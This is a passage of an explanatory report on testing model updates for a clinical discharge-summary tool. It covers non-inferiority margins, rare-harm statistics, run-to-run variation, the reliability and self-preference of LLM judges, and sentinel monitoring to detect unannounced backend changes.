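Chishti and colleagues call such limits a "production contract". The vendor writes down what the system must do, groups the test cases by risk, runs each case several times and compares each group's results with that group's threshold. If any group fails, a "compatibility gate" blocks the update until someone has reviewed it. The vendor can then change the prompt or workflow, or fall back to another model, but must test again. Their example is a programming assistant that must pass more than 95% of its database tests, follow the required format every time and commit no security violations. A contract for the discharge tool might require that no past incident recurs, that the software can read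 every medication list, and that accuracy falls by no more than one percentage point overall and two in any group of patients.

Chishti and colleagues tried the method on seven Claude models with 25 programming prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand through the web interface. Database and login code stayed fairly stable across models, while structured output often broke, which an overall score could have hidden. This is reasonable evidence for grouping cases by risk. But they chose their thresholds by intuition and didn't test whether the gates prevent failures in a working product. One database function passed all its tests with Sonnet 4 and failed one of them the next day. They suspect an unannounced change, though with so few runs it could easily have been randomness.

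### Non-inferiority margins

A limit such as "no more than two points worse" is a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss the hospital will accept. The new version passes only if the data rule out a larger loss with a chosen level of confidence, usually 95%. In the 1,000-case example, testers can be 95% confident that the new version is at least 0.5 points better overall, so it passes.

Small groups are much harder to test. Suppose 100 of the cases are children and each version gets 92 right, with the new version fixing four of the old version's errors and making four new ones. Reporting that the test found no difference would be misleading, because the data can't rule out a loss of up to about 4.7 points. The new version therefore fails a two-point margin. If the versions are equally accurate and only one of them is right on 8% of cases, the test would need about 540 children's cases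 to give the new version an even chance of passing, and about 1,240 to give it an 80% chance. A hospital that can't collect that many could accept a wider margin for children or turn the tool off for them.

Many testers would instead accept the new version unless they found a significant loss. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, show that this rule can accept losses larger than the allowed margin. They simulated an update with 32 groups of 512 cases, in which one group's loss was a tenth larger than its margin. The rule accepted the update 99.7% of the time, and a non-inferiority test accepted it 2.6% of the time. Because the loss was so close to the margin, the first figure doesn't mean that the rule would miss a much larger one. But in another of their calculations, with a noisy measurement, the rule accepted a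 loss four times the margin 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test accepted it less than 0.1% of the time.

The same mistake is possible with the four-cell results. If 12 dangerous errors get through in 1,000 drafts with the old model and 17 with the new one, the difference isn't statistically significant, even if the two models' errors are all in different cases. Yet the true increase could then be as large as 14 per 1,000, more than doubling the current rate, so a finding of "no significant increase in dangerous errors" would give the hospital very little information.

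The tests don't need a stricter confidence level when every group must pass, because the chance that an unsafe version passes all of them can't exceed its chance of passing the one it should fail. But a good version can fail by chance, and that risk grows with the number of groups. Zhang and colleagues also tested small models that read handwritten digits, with only 35 to 37 test cases per digit. None of the proposed updates passed, although some were more accurate than the model in use.

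Losses within the margin can also add up. If each update may lose one point, five updates in a row can lose almost five points without any of them failing. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) call this "bio-creep", a term from drug trials, and found it regularly in simulations of simple approval rules. They suggest setting a separate margin for each measure, such as missed cases and false alarms, and accepting an update only if it stays within every margin and improves at least one measure.

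Comparing each update with the original version as well as the current one limits how much performance can be lost over successive updates, although repeated testing still gives bad updates more chances to pass by luck. The vendor should save the original version's outputs on the test suite for these comparisons, because it won't be able to produce them after the model is retired.

### Rare harms

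The most serious errors may be so rare that none occur in the test suite. By the *rule of three*, if none of n independent cases fails, testers can be 95% confident that the true failure rate, p, is below about 3/n. This is because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. CARE's minimum of 299 calibration documents for a 1% target rests on the same calculation.

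Finding no failures in 300 cases shows only that the failure rate is below about 1%. In a hospital that discharges 100 patients a day, that could mean about one failure a day. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases without a failure, or about 4,750 in total if one fails. Running the same 300 cases ten times doesn't count as 3,000 cases, because the repeats don't show how the model handles patients unlike those 300.

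Choosing test cases deliberately can reduce the number needed. Suppose doctors have just stopped a blood thinner for 2% of patients. If the tool handles 300 such patients without a failure, its failure rate on this group is below about 1%, so this error should affect fewer than about 1 in 5,000 discharges. The calculation works only for dangers that someone thought of, which is another reason to include a large random sample.

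At 11 minutes per document, the rate in the CARE study, reviewing 3,000 summaries would take 550 hours. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) reduces this work by having experts label only the cases where the old and new versions disagree, because identical answers can't make one version better than the other. Among tested updates that needed any labels, the method used a median of 327, compared with 2,906 for random labelling.

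However, Balachandran's guarantee doesn't cover open-ended text that someone has to judge. Two language models will almost never write the same discharge summary, so they would disagree on nearly every case. The method might still work for narrower outputs, such as the drugs and doses that software extracts from each draft. Even then, nobody would review errors that both versions make, so the method can show that a new version is no worse than the old one, but not that it is safe.

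### Run-to-run variation

Some flips are not caused by the update. Kübler and colleagues ran the same Llama model twice on about 25,000 questions with its temperature set to zero, which in theory should make it give identical answers. The scores changed on 1.3% of the questions, and changing the hardware or the serving software raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. These changes come from rounding. Computers get slightly different totals when they add the same numbers in a different order, and occasionally this changes the model's choice of word. Gains nearly offset flips, so overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 percentage points.

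At those rates, a 1,000-case suite would show between 13 and 28 changes, about half of them negative flips, even if the model stayed the same. Some of the 30 flips in the invented example could easily be noise of this sort. Higher temperatures produce more of it. If both versions get a case right 90% of the time, a single run of each has a 9% chance of showing a negative flip on that case. Running the old version twice and comparing the results is an easy way to learn how many flips to expect from noise.

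Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used ten runs per question to separate real changes from noise in 2,000 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to 3.1, but physics got worse overall. Across all the questions, 11.0% became reliably easier for the model and 10.3% reliably harder (both counts are higher elsewhere in the paper). When Cacioli compared single runs instead, 83 of the 329 apparent changes (25%) weren't reliable in the ten-run test, and 42% of the reliable changes were missed. The single runs used a different temperature, which may explain part of the mismatch.

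Cacioli considers three runs per question enough for a fairly reliable comparison. That may be true of routine cases, but dangerous ones need more. If the new version gives a lethal dose in 10% of runs on a particular case, three runs have a 27% chance of showing it at least once. Ten runs have a 65% chance, and 29 runs a 95% chance. Testers also shouldn't score such a case by majority vote, because a patient gets only one draft. A case that fails in one run out of ten should count as a failure.

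Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by removing questions whose results never change. In one large test, 5,604 of 12,032 questions had the same result in all ten runs. Removing them would nearly halve the test and still keep 86–89% of the flips they saw in two compressed versions of the model. That makes sense when the only goal is to check whether a model has got worse overall, though the shortened test no longer measures its accuracy. A safety suite should keep the cases the old model always got right, since doctors are least likely to expect a mistake there.

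### Reviewing and deciding

Once the runs are complete, clinicians should read every output that is dangerous in the new version but wasn't in the old one, even if it occurred in only one run. Reviewing 30 of these at 11 minutes each would take about five and a half hours. The reviewers shouldn't know which version wrote each draft, so testers should mix in some of the old version's errors. The reviewers then decide how serious each error is and whether several have the same cause. Shared causes matter because six wrong doses from one misread table may be easy to fix, while six unrelated ones suggest that there are more errors to find.

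If the new version meets every limit and the review finds nothing unacceptable, the vendor can accept it for the next stage, which may be shadow running on live cases. If it fails, the vendor might reword the prompt, add a check or recalibrate the layer. Zhang and colleagues point out that a repair after a failed test starts a new attempt, which needs new data or a plan for repeated testing set from the start. The vendor already knows which cases the new version failed, so a repaired version that passes them proves little.

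The vendor can also reject the new version and keep the old one until its retirement date.

Sheng and Lu tried using the new model but sending the riskiest cases to the old one. They first looked for signals that could predict a negative flip. For multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, the best signal was usually the new model's own confidence. For harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities the two models assigned to the same text helped more often. No signal worked best across all the tasks and updates, and combining several rarely helped.

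The confidence signal also looked better than it would be in practice. Among questions the old model had got right on the hard multiple-choice test, it ranked a flip as riskier than a non-flip 82–85% of the time. In live use, nobody knows which questions those are. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, the figure fell to 59–63%, where guessing would score 50%.

In three examples, Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. A signal that compared the two models caught 27–31% of the flips. But sending cases back also lost some of the new model's gains, and accuracy changed by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 percentage points. The 1.8-point gain amounted to about three programming problems out of 164, and they chose the signals after seeing the results.

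The models were all small (7 to 9 billion parameters), and none of the tasks was clinical. Computing the signals also requires access to a model's internal probabilities or activity, which companies that rent out closed models generally don't provide. Even if the method worked well, the old model would have to stay available. This isn't yet a practical option for a clinical vendor whose underlying model is about to be retired.

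### Stale, leaked and overused suites

A fixed test suite slowly becomes less useful because its cases stop resembling current patients as new drugs appear, guidelines change and staff use the tool in new ways. The vendor can keep past incidents in the suite permanently, because a repeat would be unacceptable in any year, and add a fresh random sample of recent cases for each update. Both the old and new versions then have to run on that sample.

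Reference answers can also change. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) describes repeated revisions to MedCalc-Bench, a public test of medical calculations. Its maintainers fixed faulty calculators and replaced mismatched notes, but different groups continued to use different versions. The accuracy Anthropic reported for its healthcare product seems to match the original test better than a later revision. Test suites need version numbers, as models do, because a hospital that compares an old model's published score on one version with a new model's score on another may be measuring the corrections to the test.

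Leakage is harder to detect. If the cases are public, a new model may have seen the answers in training, as could have happened with the UK licensing questions. Private cases are safer if the contract stops the model's provider from training on them. Comparing scores on existing and freshly written cases also gives a rough check. Suppose the old version scores 92% on both sets, but the new version scores 97% on the existing cases and 91% on the fresh ones. Its apparent improvement may come from having seen the existing cases.

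The vendor can also produce the same pattern by adjusting the prompt until the suite passes. Ueno and colleagues, who worked on automating prompt changes at IBM Japan, assumed that developers would use the regression tests as training material for the new prompt. This is convenient, but it makes the tests too lenient, just as tuning on calibration documents would make those too lenient. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, testers tried 100 harmful candidates on the same data and accepted any that passed. They released a harmful candidate 97.5% of the time, although each test had only a 5% error rate. Correcting for the number of candidates reduced the rate of harmful releases to 3.0%.

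Overuse of test data also causes mistakes with real data. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied conventional prediction models whose developers chose the best-looking update and judged it on the same data. On new data, between 12.5% and 25.6% of the accepted updates were no better than the old model, or were worse. Among updates that seemed to gain half a percentage point or less, the share was 38–64%. Sunaryono proposes choosing each update on one part of the data, judging it on another, and accepting it only if the gain is clearly larger than a set margin. This reduced the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. On 12 clinical tasks, the share fell from 20% to zero, though the tasks came from only six data sources. None of the models was a language model, but choosing the best of many noisy scores creates the same statistical problem for language models.

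The vendor should divide its test suite in two. Its developers can use one part as often as they need while they rework the prompt. A separate team withholds the other part until the configuration is frozen, uses it once to decide whether to switch, and then releases it to the developers. The vendor needs a new withheld set for each update and has to prepare it early enough to run the old model on it before that model is retired.

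## Grading the tests when the grader is also a model

Grading the results takes much longer than running the withheld cases. If the vendor runs 1,000 cases three times on both versions, clinicians will have to read 6,000 discharge summaries, which would take about 1,100 hours at 11 minutes each. Ordinary software can compare a dose with a medication list, but it can't easily tell whether a summary leaves out something the family doctor needs to know. Vendors therefore often use a *judge model*, a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The review *Artificial Authority* describes a judge that graded each summary of a patient's records in 22 seconds, while physicians took about 10 minutes. At that speed, 6,000 summaries would take about 37 hours of computing time, and the vendor can have many graded at once.

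The judge is a second model that can change during testing, because its provider can update or retire it. It may also make the same mistakes as the backend, and it may favour text that resembles its own.

### How well judges agree with clinicians

LLM judges can do well on narrow tasks with explicit criteria. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge sorted an AI system's answers to surgical patients' questions into four categories and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time.

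Results on longer clinical documents are worse. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026) compared six judges with experts on German hospital texts. In letters to cancer patients, the judge that found the most errors missed 10% of the major and critical ones and raised many false alarms, while the weakest judge missed 87%. On summaries of clinical reports, one of the better judges rated accuracy too high far more often than too low.

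A judge can also be reliable on one criterion and poor on another, so *AI Consilium* (2026) recommends checking it against physicians separately for each. The judge needs the right evidence too. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes planting errors in the work of AI agents that use patient records. To catch the errors, judges had to see what the record system had returned, because the agent's final answer could hide them. The discharge tool's judge would likewise need the patient's notes and medication list as well as the draft.

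### What a judge's errors do to the result

Two numbers describe a judge that labels drafts as dangerous or safe. *Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous drafts that it flags, and *specificity* is the share of safe drafts that it passes. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, a true error rate of 4%. The vendor grades them with its usual judge and then with an updated one:

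| | Old judge (sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%) | Updated judge (sensitivity 90%, specificity 97%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous drafts flagged | 32 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Safe drafts flagged | 48 of 960 | about 29 of 960 |
| Error rate according to the judge | 8% | about 6.5% |

The old judge gives an error rate twice the true one because safe drafts are so common that its 5% false-alarm rate produces more flags than real errors do. If the vendor changed the judge and the backend together, it could report a fall from 8% to 6.5% when nothing had improved for patients. Even if the new backend were worse, with a true error rate of 5%, the updated judge would give about 7.4%, which would still look like an improvement over 8%.

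Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

With the old judge, this gives (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The numerator subtracts the 5% of drafts that the judge would flag even if none were dangerous. Dividing by 0.75 is necessary because each extra percentage point of dangerous drafts raises the share the judge flags by only 0.75 points. The updated judge's figures also give 4%.

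The invented error rates are realistic for a good judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a non-clinical task, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%.

Clinicians have to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a sample, and small mistakes in specificity matter a great deal when errors are rare. Suppose they used 50 dangerous drafts and 200 safe ones. The 95% confidence interval for the corrected 4% would run from zero to about 8% by Lee and colleagues' method. If the clinicians had instead graded 250 randomly chosen drafts themselves and found 10 dangerous ones, the interval would be about 2% to 7%. In this example, using the judge gives a less precise estimate of the error rate than the clinicians' own grading would.

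The judge is more useful for deciding which drafts clinicians should read. They could review the 80 it flagged in about 15 hours, instead of 183 for the full set, and would find 32 of the 40 dangerous drafts. They should also read a random sample of the drafts it passed, because the other eight are among them. Clinicians must also confirm apparent negative flips, where the judge passes the old version's draft but flags the new one's. Even if each version wrote 1,000 safe drafts, a judge with 95% specificity would produce about 48 such flips, assuming its mistakes on the two versions were independent.

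### When the correction makes things worse

The formula works for a new backend only if the judge grades its drafts as accurately as it graded the old one's. Suppose the new backend cuts the true error rate from 4% to 2%, but its unfamiliar style lowers the judge's specificity from 95% to 90%. The judge would flag 11.4% of drafts. If the vendor corrected that figure with the old specificity, it would estimate an error rate of 8.5% and conclude that the rate had more than doubled.

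*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of mistake in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judge models scored it about 12 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the false gap to 22 points with one judge and 33 with the other. The judges were barely better than chance at grading Gemma's answers, so the denominator of the correction formula was close to zero, which magnified every error.

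Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts from a separate set of human grades for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. A vendor using it therefore needs clinicians to grade some of the new backend's drafts. The method put Gemma ahead by 13 to 15 points, which was still too much.

The same problem arises with clinical answers. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells models to hold back when they lack evidence. According to the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, the prompt reduced unsafe, overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the reduction was only 13.1 points. In a sample of 120 answers, physicians considered 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano flagged 44%.

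The rates at which the two judges marked answers unsafe differed by 54 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash but by less than 5 for Grok 4.3. If a hospital had used only GPT-5.4-nano to compare those two models, its results would have reflected how that judge grades as well as how safe the models are. The physicians found few unsafe answers, so Afrasyab's estimate of the judge's sensitivity is very uncertain, but the evidence that it marked too many safe answers as unsafe is much stronger.

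### Shared blind spots and family preference

A judge from the same developer as the backend may miss the errors that the backend tends to make, and it may favor a familiar style. The two OpenAI models that supplied CARE's labels and ratings might have missed such errors. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own answers to physicians' questions higher than outside judges ranked them. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of this bias, so blinding is a weak safeguard.

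Models differ in how much they favor their own answers when grading. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one Gemma model overrated its own answers by nearly 11 points on a health benchmark, while Llama models showed no strong preference for their own answers or those of other Llama models.

Choosing a judge from another family helps only partly. Pakull and colleagues compared discharge summaries written by people and by a Qwen model, and all six judges favoured the model's summaries. Some favoured them more strongly than the Qwen model did when it served as a judge. A general bias towards machine-written prose may largely cancel out when a vendor compares two backends, but it would distort a comparison with doctors' summaries. If a vendor is moving from a GPT model to a Claude model, the judge should come from neither family, or it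 could favour one side.

### When the judge is updated

*Negative flips* also occur in models used as judges. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* tested 23 versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models, using fixed prompts to have them grade how relevant passages were to search queries from 0 to 3. It counted a regression whenever an older version matched the human grade exactly and a newer one didn't.

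Newer versions weren't consistently better at grading. With a prompt that asked directly for a grade, exact agreement on one set of queries fell from 56% for GPT-4o mini to 36% for GPT-5 mini. With a prompt that made the model work through a list of questions first, it rose from 39% to 45%.

The Llama regression rates mentioned earlier, 6.7% from version 3 to 3.1 and 21.8% in the other direction, come from the direct prompt. The paper describes them as shares of the starting model's correct grades, but they fit its other results only as shares of all the passages. Agreement rose by about 15 points, from roughly 23.4% to 38.6%, which is very close to the difference between the two regression rates. The update therefore lost about 29% of the grades that Llama 3 had got right, and going back would lose more than half of those that Llama 3.1 got right. Llama 3 was a poor judge, with agreement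 below the 25% expected from random guessing among four grades. A small update to a better judge, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, was much less disruptive, with a regression rate of 2.3%.

These percentages don't carry over to clinical review, because the task is different, many of the models are small, and an exact match on a four-point scale is a stricter requirement than a correct verdict of "dangerous" or "safe". But there is no obvious reason why a clinical judging prompt would be immune, so clinicians who have validated one with one model version should recheck it with the next. They should also read some of the judge's explanations, because in 18% of the regressions with the question-based prompt, the newer Gemini model's reasoning was sound but its grade contradicted it.

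Other studies have found that updates can make a judge stricter or more lenient, or make its scores useless. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new judges score the same research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient than its predecessor, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. An updated Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each one. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports that strictness shifted after all five updates it covers, and that the direction varied even within one model family.

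Zhang and Yang suggest running about 200 test gradings before using a new judge. If its scores have only moved up or down, recalibration may be enough. If it ranks the items differently, the old outputs need regrading, because no adjustment of the old scores can recover the new order. If it no longer separates good outputs from bad ones, the vendor shouldn't use it. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs for these cases after seeing some of their data, so the cut-offs are provisional.

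### Anchor sets

Testers check the judge against an *anchor set*, a collection of outputs that people have already graded. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* (Wiese, 2026) is a preregistered ten-week study of three AI services. Each week the services answered the same 240 prompts, none of them specifically clinical. Trained raters scored the answers for correctness without knowing which service had written them, and their scores were the main outcome. By that measure, one service stayed stable, one improved, and one became markedly worse partway through.

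A judge model, GPT-4 Turbo, also compared answers in pairs. Judge models often favour an answer because of its position in the pair, so Wiese estimated this bias from 30 anchor prompts a week and subtracted it from the judge's other verdicts. Agreement with the human raters, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for the same ranking, 0 for no relation), rose from 0.38–0.52 to 0.59–0.68. Ignoring ties, the judge and the raters would then put about 80–84% of pairs in the same order, up from 69–76%.

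This is decent evidence that a small weekly set of human grades can make a judge more useful. But the method corrected only position bias and wouldn't help with a judge that overlooks omissions. Wiese also used the same judge version throughout, so the study doesn't show whether the human grades can correct for the effects of a judge update.

Anchors, which are outputs that testers saved earlier, can at least reveal an update to the judge. A change in the product can't alter them, so if the judge's scores on them shift, the judge must have changed (Li, 2026, *Who Drifted*). Li tested this by replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, which moved average scores by no more than about 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors, the method detected the change in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors, rescored less often, it detected the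 change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

Even if the judge model stays the same, it can agree less with people when the cases it grades change, which *PromptOps* (2026) calls "judge drift". Saved anchors therefore can't show how well the judge will grade a new backend's drafts. The vendor needs a permanent set of clinician-graded drafts to detect changes in the judge, and a fresh set from each new backend to estimate the judge's error rates on that backend's drafts.

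### Practical rules and their costs

Before comparing backends, the vendor should pin the judge's version and fix its prompt, criteria and settings. An outside provider usually hosts the judge too, so the vendor has to check that the provider won't retire it before the comparison ends. Running an open-weight judge on the vendor's own machines would remove that risk, but none of the six judges in Pakull and colleagues' study, all open-weight, was a safe substitute for experts.

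The vendor should never change the judge and the backend at the same time. If the judge must be replaced, the vendor should do it while the old backend is still in use, and have the new judge regrade that backend's saved outputs. In the earlier example, the updated judge would give both backends an error rate of 6.5%, and the false improvement would disappear. Regrading 1,000 drafts at 22 seconds each takes about six hours of computing time. The larger burden is storing the drafts and the underlying patient records securely, perhaps for years.

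Clinicians' time is the main expense. Grading 250 anchors would take one clinician about 46 hours, and adding a second would double that. A second clinician is worth having because human graders can be unreliable too. Afrasyab had to discard one physician's grades for a set of 90 answers after the physician gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of them and called 88% unsafe, compared with 6% in another set.

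The anchors must also include enough dangerous drafts to measure sensitivity. At a 4% error rate, 250 random drafts would contain about 10 dangerous ones. Testers can plant errors in safe drafts to get more, but planted errors may be easier to spot than those a model makes.

Using a judge from another model family may require a contract with another supplier and permission to send it patient data. Adding more judges is unlikely to replace clinicians. Yang, Hou and Yang found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) that pooling repeated verdicts added little when the errors were correlated, and Pakull and colleagues saw no clear benefit from combining several models. Where a fixed rule can do the grading, such as a check of a dose against the medication list, the vendor should use ordinary code instead of a judge, because no outside provider can update that code.

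## Detecting changes after release

Tests before a switch show how a configuration behaved during testing, but the discharge tool then stays in use for months and can become less safe at any point. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad advise laboratories to separate changes made by a model's provider from changes in the laboratory, because the two may need different monitoring. Identifying either kind of change doesn't show whether dangerous errors now get past the safety layer more often, so that has to be measured too.

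| Question | Signals | How they can move without harming patients |
|---|---|---|
| Has the backend changed? | Replies to fixed prompts, probabilities of individual words | The provider moves the same model to new hardware |
| Have the inputs changed? | Length of notes, missing fields, units, mix of patients | Winter brings more pneumonia |
| Has the residual error rate changed? | Graded test cases, clinician review of live drafts, incident reports | A safety campaign encourages staff to report more |

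Only the residual error rate measures safety directly, and it is the slowest and most expensive of the three to measure. The other two signals are useful as early warnings.

Input changes are the easiest to monitor because ordinary software can count them. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* recommends checking whether incoming data have changed and whether more values are missing. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units, the typical value can rise nearly ninetyfold, which a simple range check will catch. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* adds organisational signals, such as staff using a tool for purposes its instructions don't cover.

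### Repeating the same prompts

A *sentinel panel* is a small fixed set of prompts that testers run repeatedly on the live system to reveal unannounced changes. They have to compare how often each answer occurs, not just individual replies, because an unchanged model can answer the same prompt in different ways.

Suppose a vendor asks its backend model to pick a number from 1 to 10, 50 times at release and 50 times now. The model answered 7 in 30 of the replies at release, but in only 12 of the replies now. An unchanged model would produce a gap that large in fewer than one in 1,000 such comparisons. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, built a test from five such multiple-choice prompts. They first collect 1,000 replies to each prompt from a trusted source, and each later check sends every prompt 50 times and combines the evidence from all five.

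Longer text can also be compared. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) had models continue 25 Wikipedia passages about ten times each. Their test checks whether replies from two sources differ from each other, character by character, more than replies from the same source do.

These tests compare two samples at a time. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for continuous use. It collects 800 very short replies every few hours and accumulates evidence from successive comparisons. When the evidence passes a threshold, the system records a change and makes the latest sample its new baseline. A clinical vendor should also keep the sample from the configuration it validated, because after the first alarm the new baseline will come from a version that nobody has tested.

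A provider's fault may also affect only some requests. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask for random numbers or strings and look for replies that would be unusual for the expected model. They use the share of unusual replies to estimate how many requests went to a different model.

### Token probabilities and near-ties

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some providers let customers see the highest of these probabilities, which can reveal a small change in the model even if it still chooses the same token.

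Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the probabilities. These fluctuate a little from one request to the next, so the method compares averages. The main obstacle is access, since only 23% of the working endpoints they tried on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned probabilities. (An endpoint is one provider's connection to one model.)

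When the probabilities are hidden, a vendor can look for prompts where the model is almost equally likely to start its reply with either of two words. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) find these prompts by sending many short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that get different replies. Even a tiny change in the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the two words then stops appearing in the replies. They found such prompts on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. But the method depends on a very low temperature, so it can't work as designed on Anthropic's newer models, which reject non-default settings.

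The published results use different measures and different kinds of change, so the rows below aren't a ranking:

| Method | Tested by | Replies per check | Detection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice prompts | Miao and colleagues | 250 | Over 99.5% correct decisions for each of four models | $0.003–0.048 per check |
| Longer text | Gao and colleagues | About 250 | Median of 77.4% for compressed or watermarked versions of a model | Under $1 per check |
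| Accumulated evidence | Leshin and colleagues | 800 | Four of five deliberate changes at the next hourly check, the fifth after 18 checks | Not given |
| Random strings | Zhang, Zhang and Qin | Set by a pilot | 85% on average when another model answers 30% of requests | Not given |
| Token probabilities | Chauvin and colleagues (2025) | 10 | Scores a changed model above an unchanged one 91.5% of the time | $0.14 a year, hourly |
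| Near-tied prompts | Chauvin and colleagues (2026) | 15 | The same measure, 90% | $2.20 a year, hourly |

Replacing one model with another is easy to detect. The change that took 18 checks to detect was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. Faults that affect only some requests are harder to detect. The 85% figure covers only pairs of models that the pilot had found easy enough to tell apart. Also, 30% of requests is almost twice the share affected at the peak of Anthropic's 2025 routing error, which went unnoticed for weeks.

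Cost is no longer a good reason not to monitor. Asking 100 algebra questions every hour was slightly worse at detecting changes than the token-probability method, and would cost $332 a year at the same rates.

### How often backends change, and what an alarm means

The token-probability researchers monitored 189 live endpoints for up to about four months and found 37 suspected changes, a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in models with openly published weights, which many companies host. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, but by the rule of three, the true rate there could still be as high as about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed any of the 37 suspected changes. Two providers refused to give details and two didn't reply.

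The near-tie study found persistent changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host, Together AI, had redirected requests for a Mistral model to a different, larger one. These were mostly cheap endpoints, so the rate is probably a poor guide to the services that clinical vendors use.

An alarm doesn't mean that patients are at risk. In December 2025, the system built by Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. At another host, nearly every check triggered an alarm. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the change in output explained only about 39% of the variation in the change in accuracy on programming problems.

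Changing the settings can also trigger an alarm. When Miao and colleagues kept DeepSeek's model the same but asked for replies in lower case or in a fixed format, their test flagged it at least 99% of the time. The vendor therefore has to run its sentinel prompts with the same settings every time, and collect a new baseline whenever it deliberately changes those settings.

The test also has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each check. That is reasonable for a single audit, but a vendor that ran it daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. The headline accuracy barely reflects this problem, because 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a model that had changed. Repeating the check after an alarm, before calling anyone, would remove most of the false alarms, since two in a row should occur by chance in only about 1 in 400 pairs of checks.

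The absence of an alarm doesn't prove safety either. If a provider tightens its filter for messages about self-harm, the model's answers to a number-picking test may not change, so the vendor's panel also needs clinical prompts. A hospital that can reach the model only through the vendor's product can still submit fictional patients to the product, which also tests the prompt, the retrieval and the safety layer. Once an alarm from a cheap test is confirmed, it makes sense to rerun the regression suite.

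### A control panel for patient-facing models

Hospital laboratories check their machines by repeatedly measuring samples with known values. Harada adapted this idea for chatbots that answer patients, using a task with no medical content:

1. The panel has ten materials as anchors, from marshmallow to steel, and five concepts that come up in sensitive conversations: life, kindness, silence, justice and death.
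2. In each of 190 trials, the model imagines two of these items as solids of the same size and chooses the harder one. It also gives its confidence from 0 to 100.
3. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model converts the choices into a scale on which marshmallow scores 0 and steel 100.
4. Staff rerun the panel at scheduled intervals or after an update, and a shift beyond a threshold set in advance triggers clinical review.

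Harada carried out the first three steps in one session with ChatGPT 5.4 on 25 March 2026. The model chose the same winner in all 64 pairs that the panel repeated. Kindness scored 14 and death 87. A locally run model repeated its choice in 58 of the 64 pairs and ranked a sheet of polycarbonate above steel, which Harada treats as a reason for review.

The fourth step is only a proposal. Harada doesn't specify how often to rerun the panel or what numerical threshold to use, and did not rerun it after an update, so the study doesn't show that the panel can detect an update. Setting the threshold may be difficult. Silence scored 21 in the main session, with a 95% interval of 12 to 24, but 50 in an earlier pilot. The pilot may have used different prompts or materials, but an interval from one session could still be much too narrow to use as an alarm limit.

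It is also unclear what a clinician should do if a chatbot starts rating death as softer than porcelain. Harada accepts that the scale has no established link to patient harm and suggests that later panels use clinical scales, such as urgency or the threshold for telling someone to seek help, which seems the better use of the method.

### A control chart for failures

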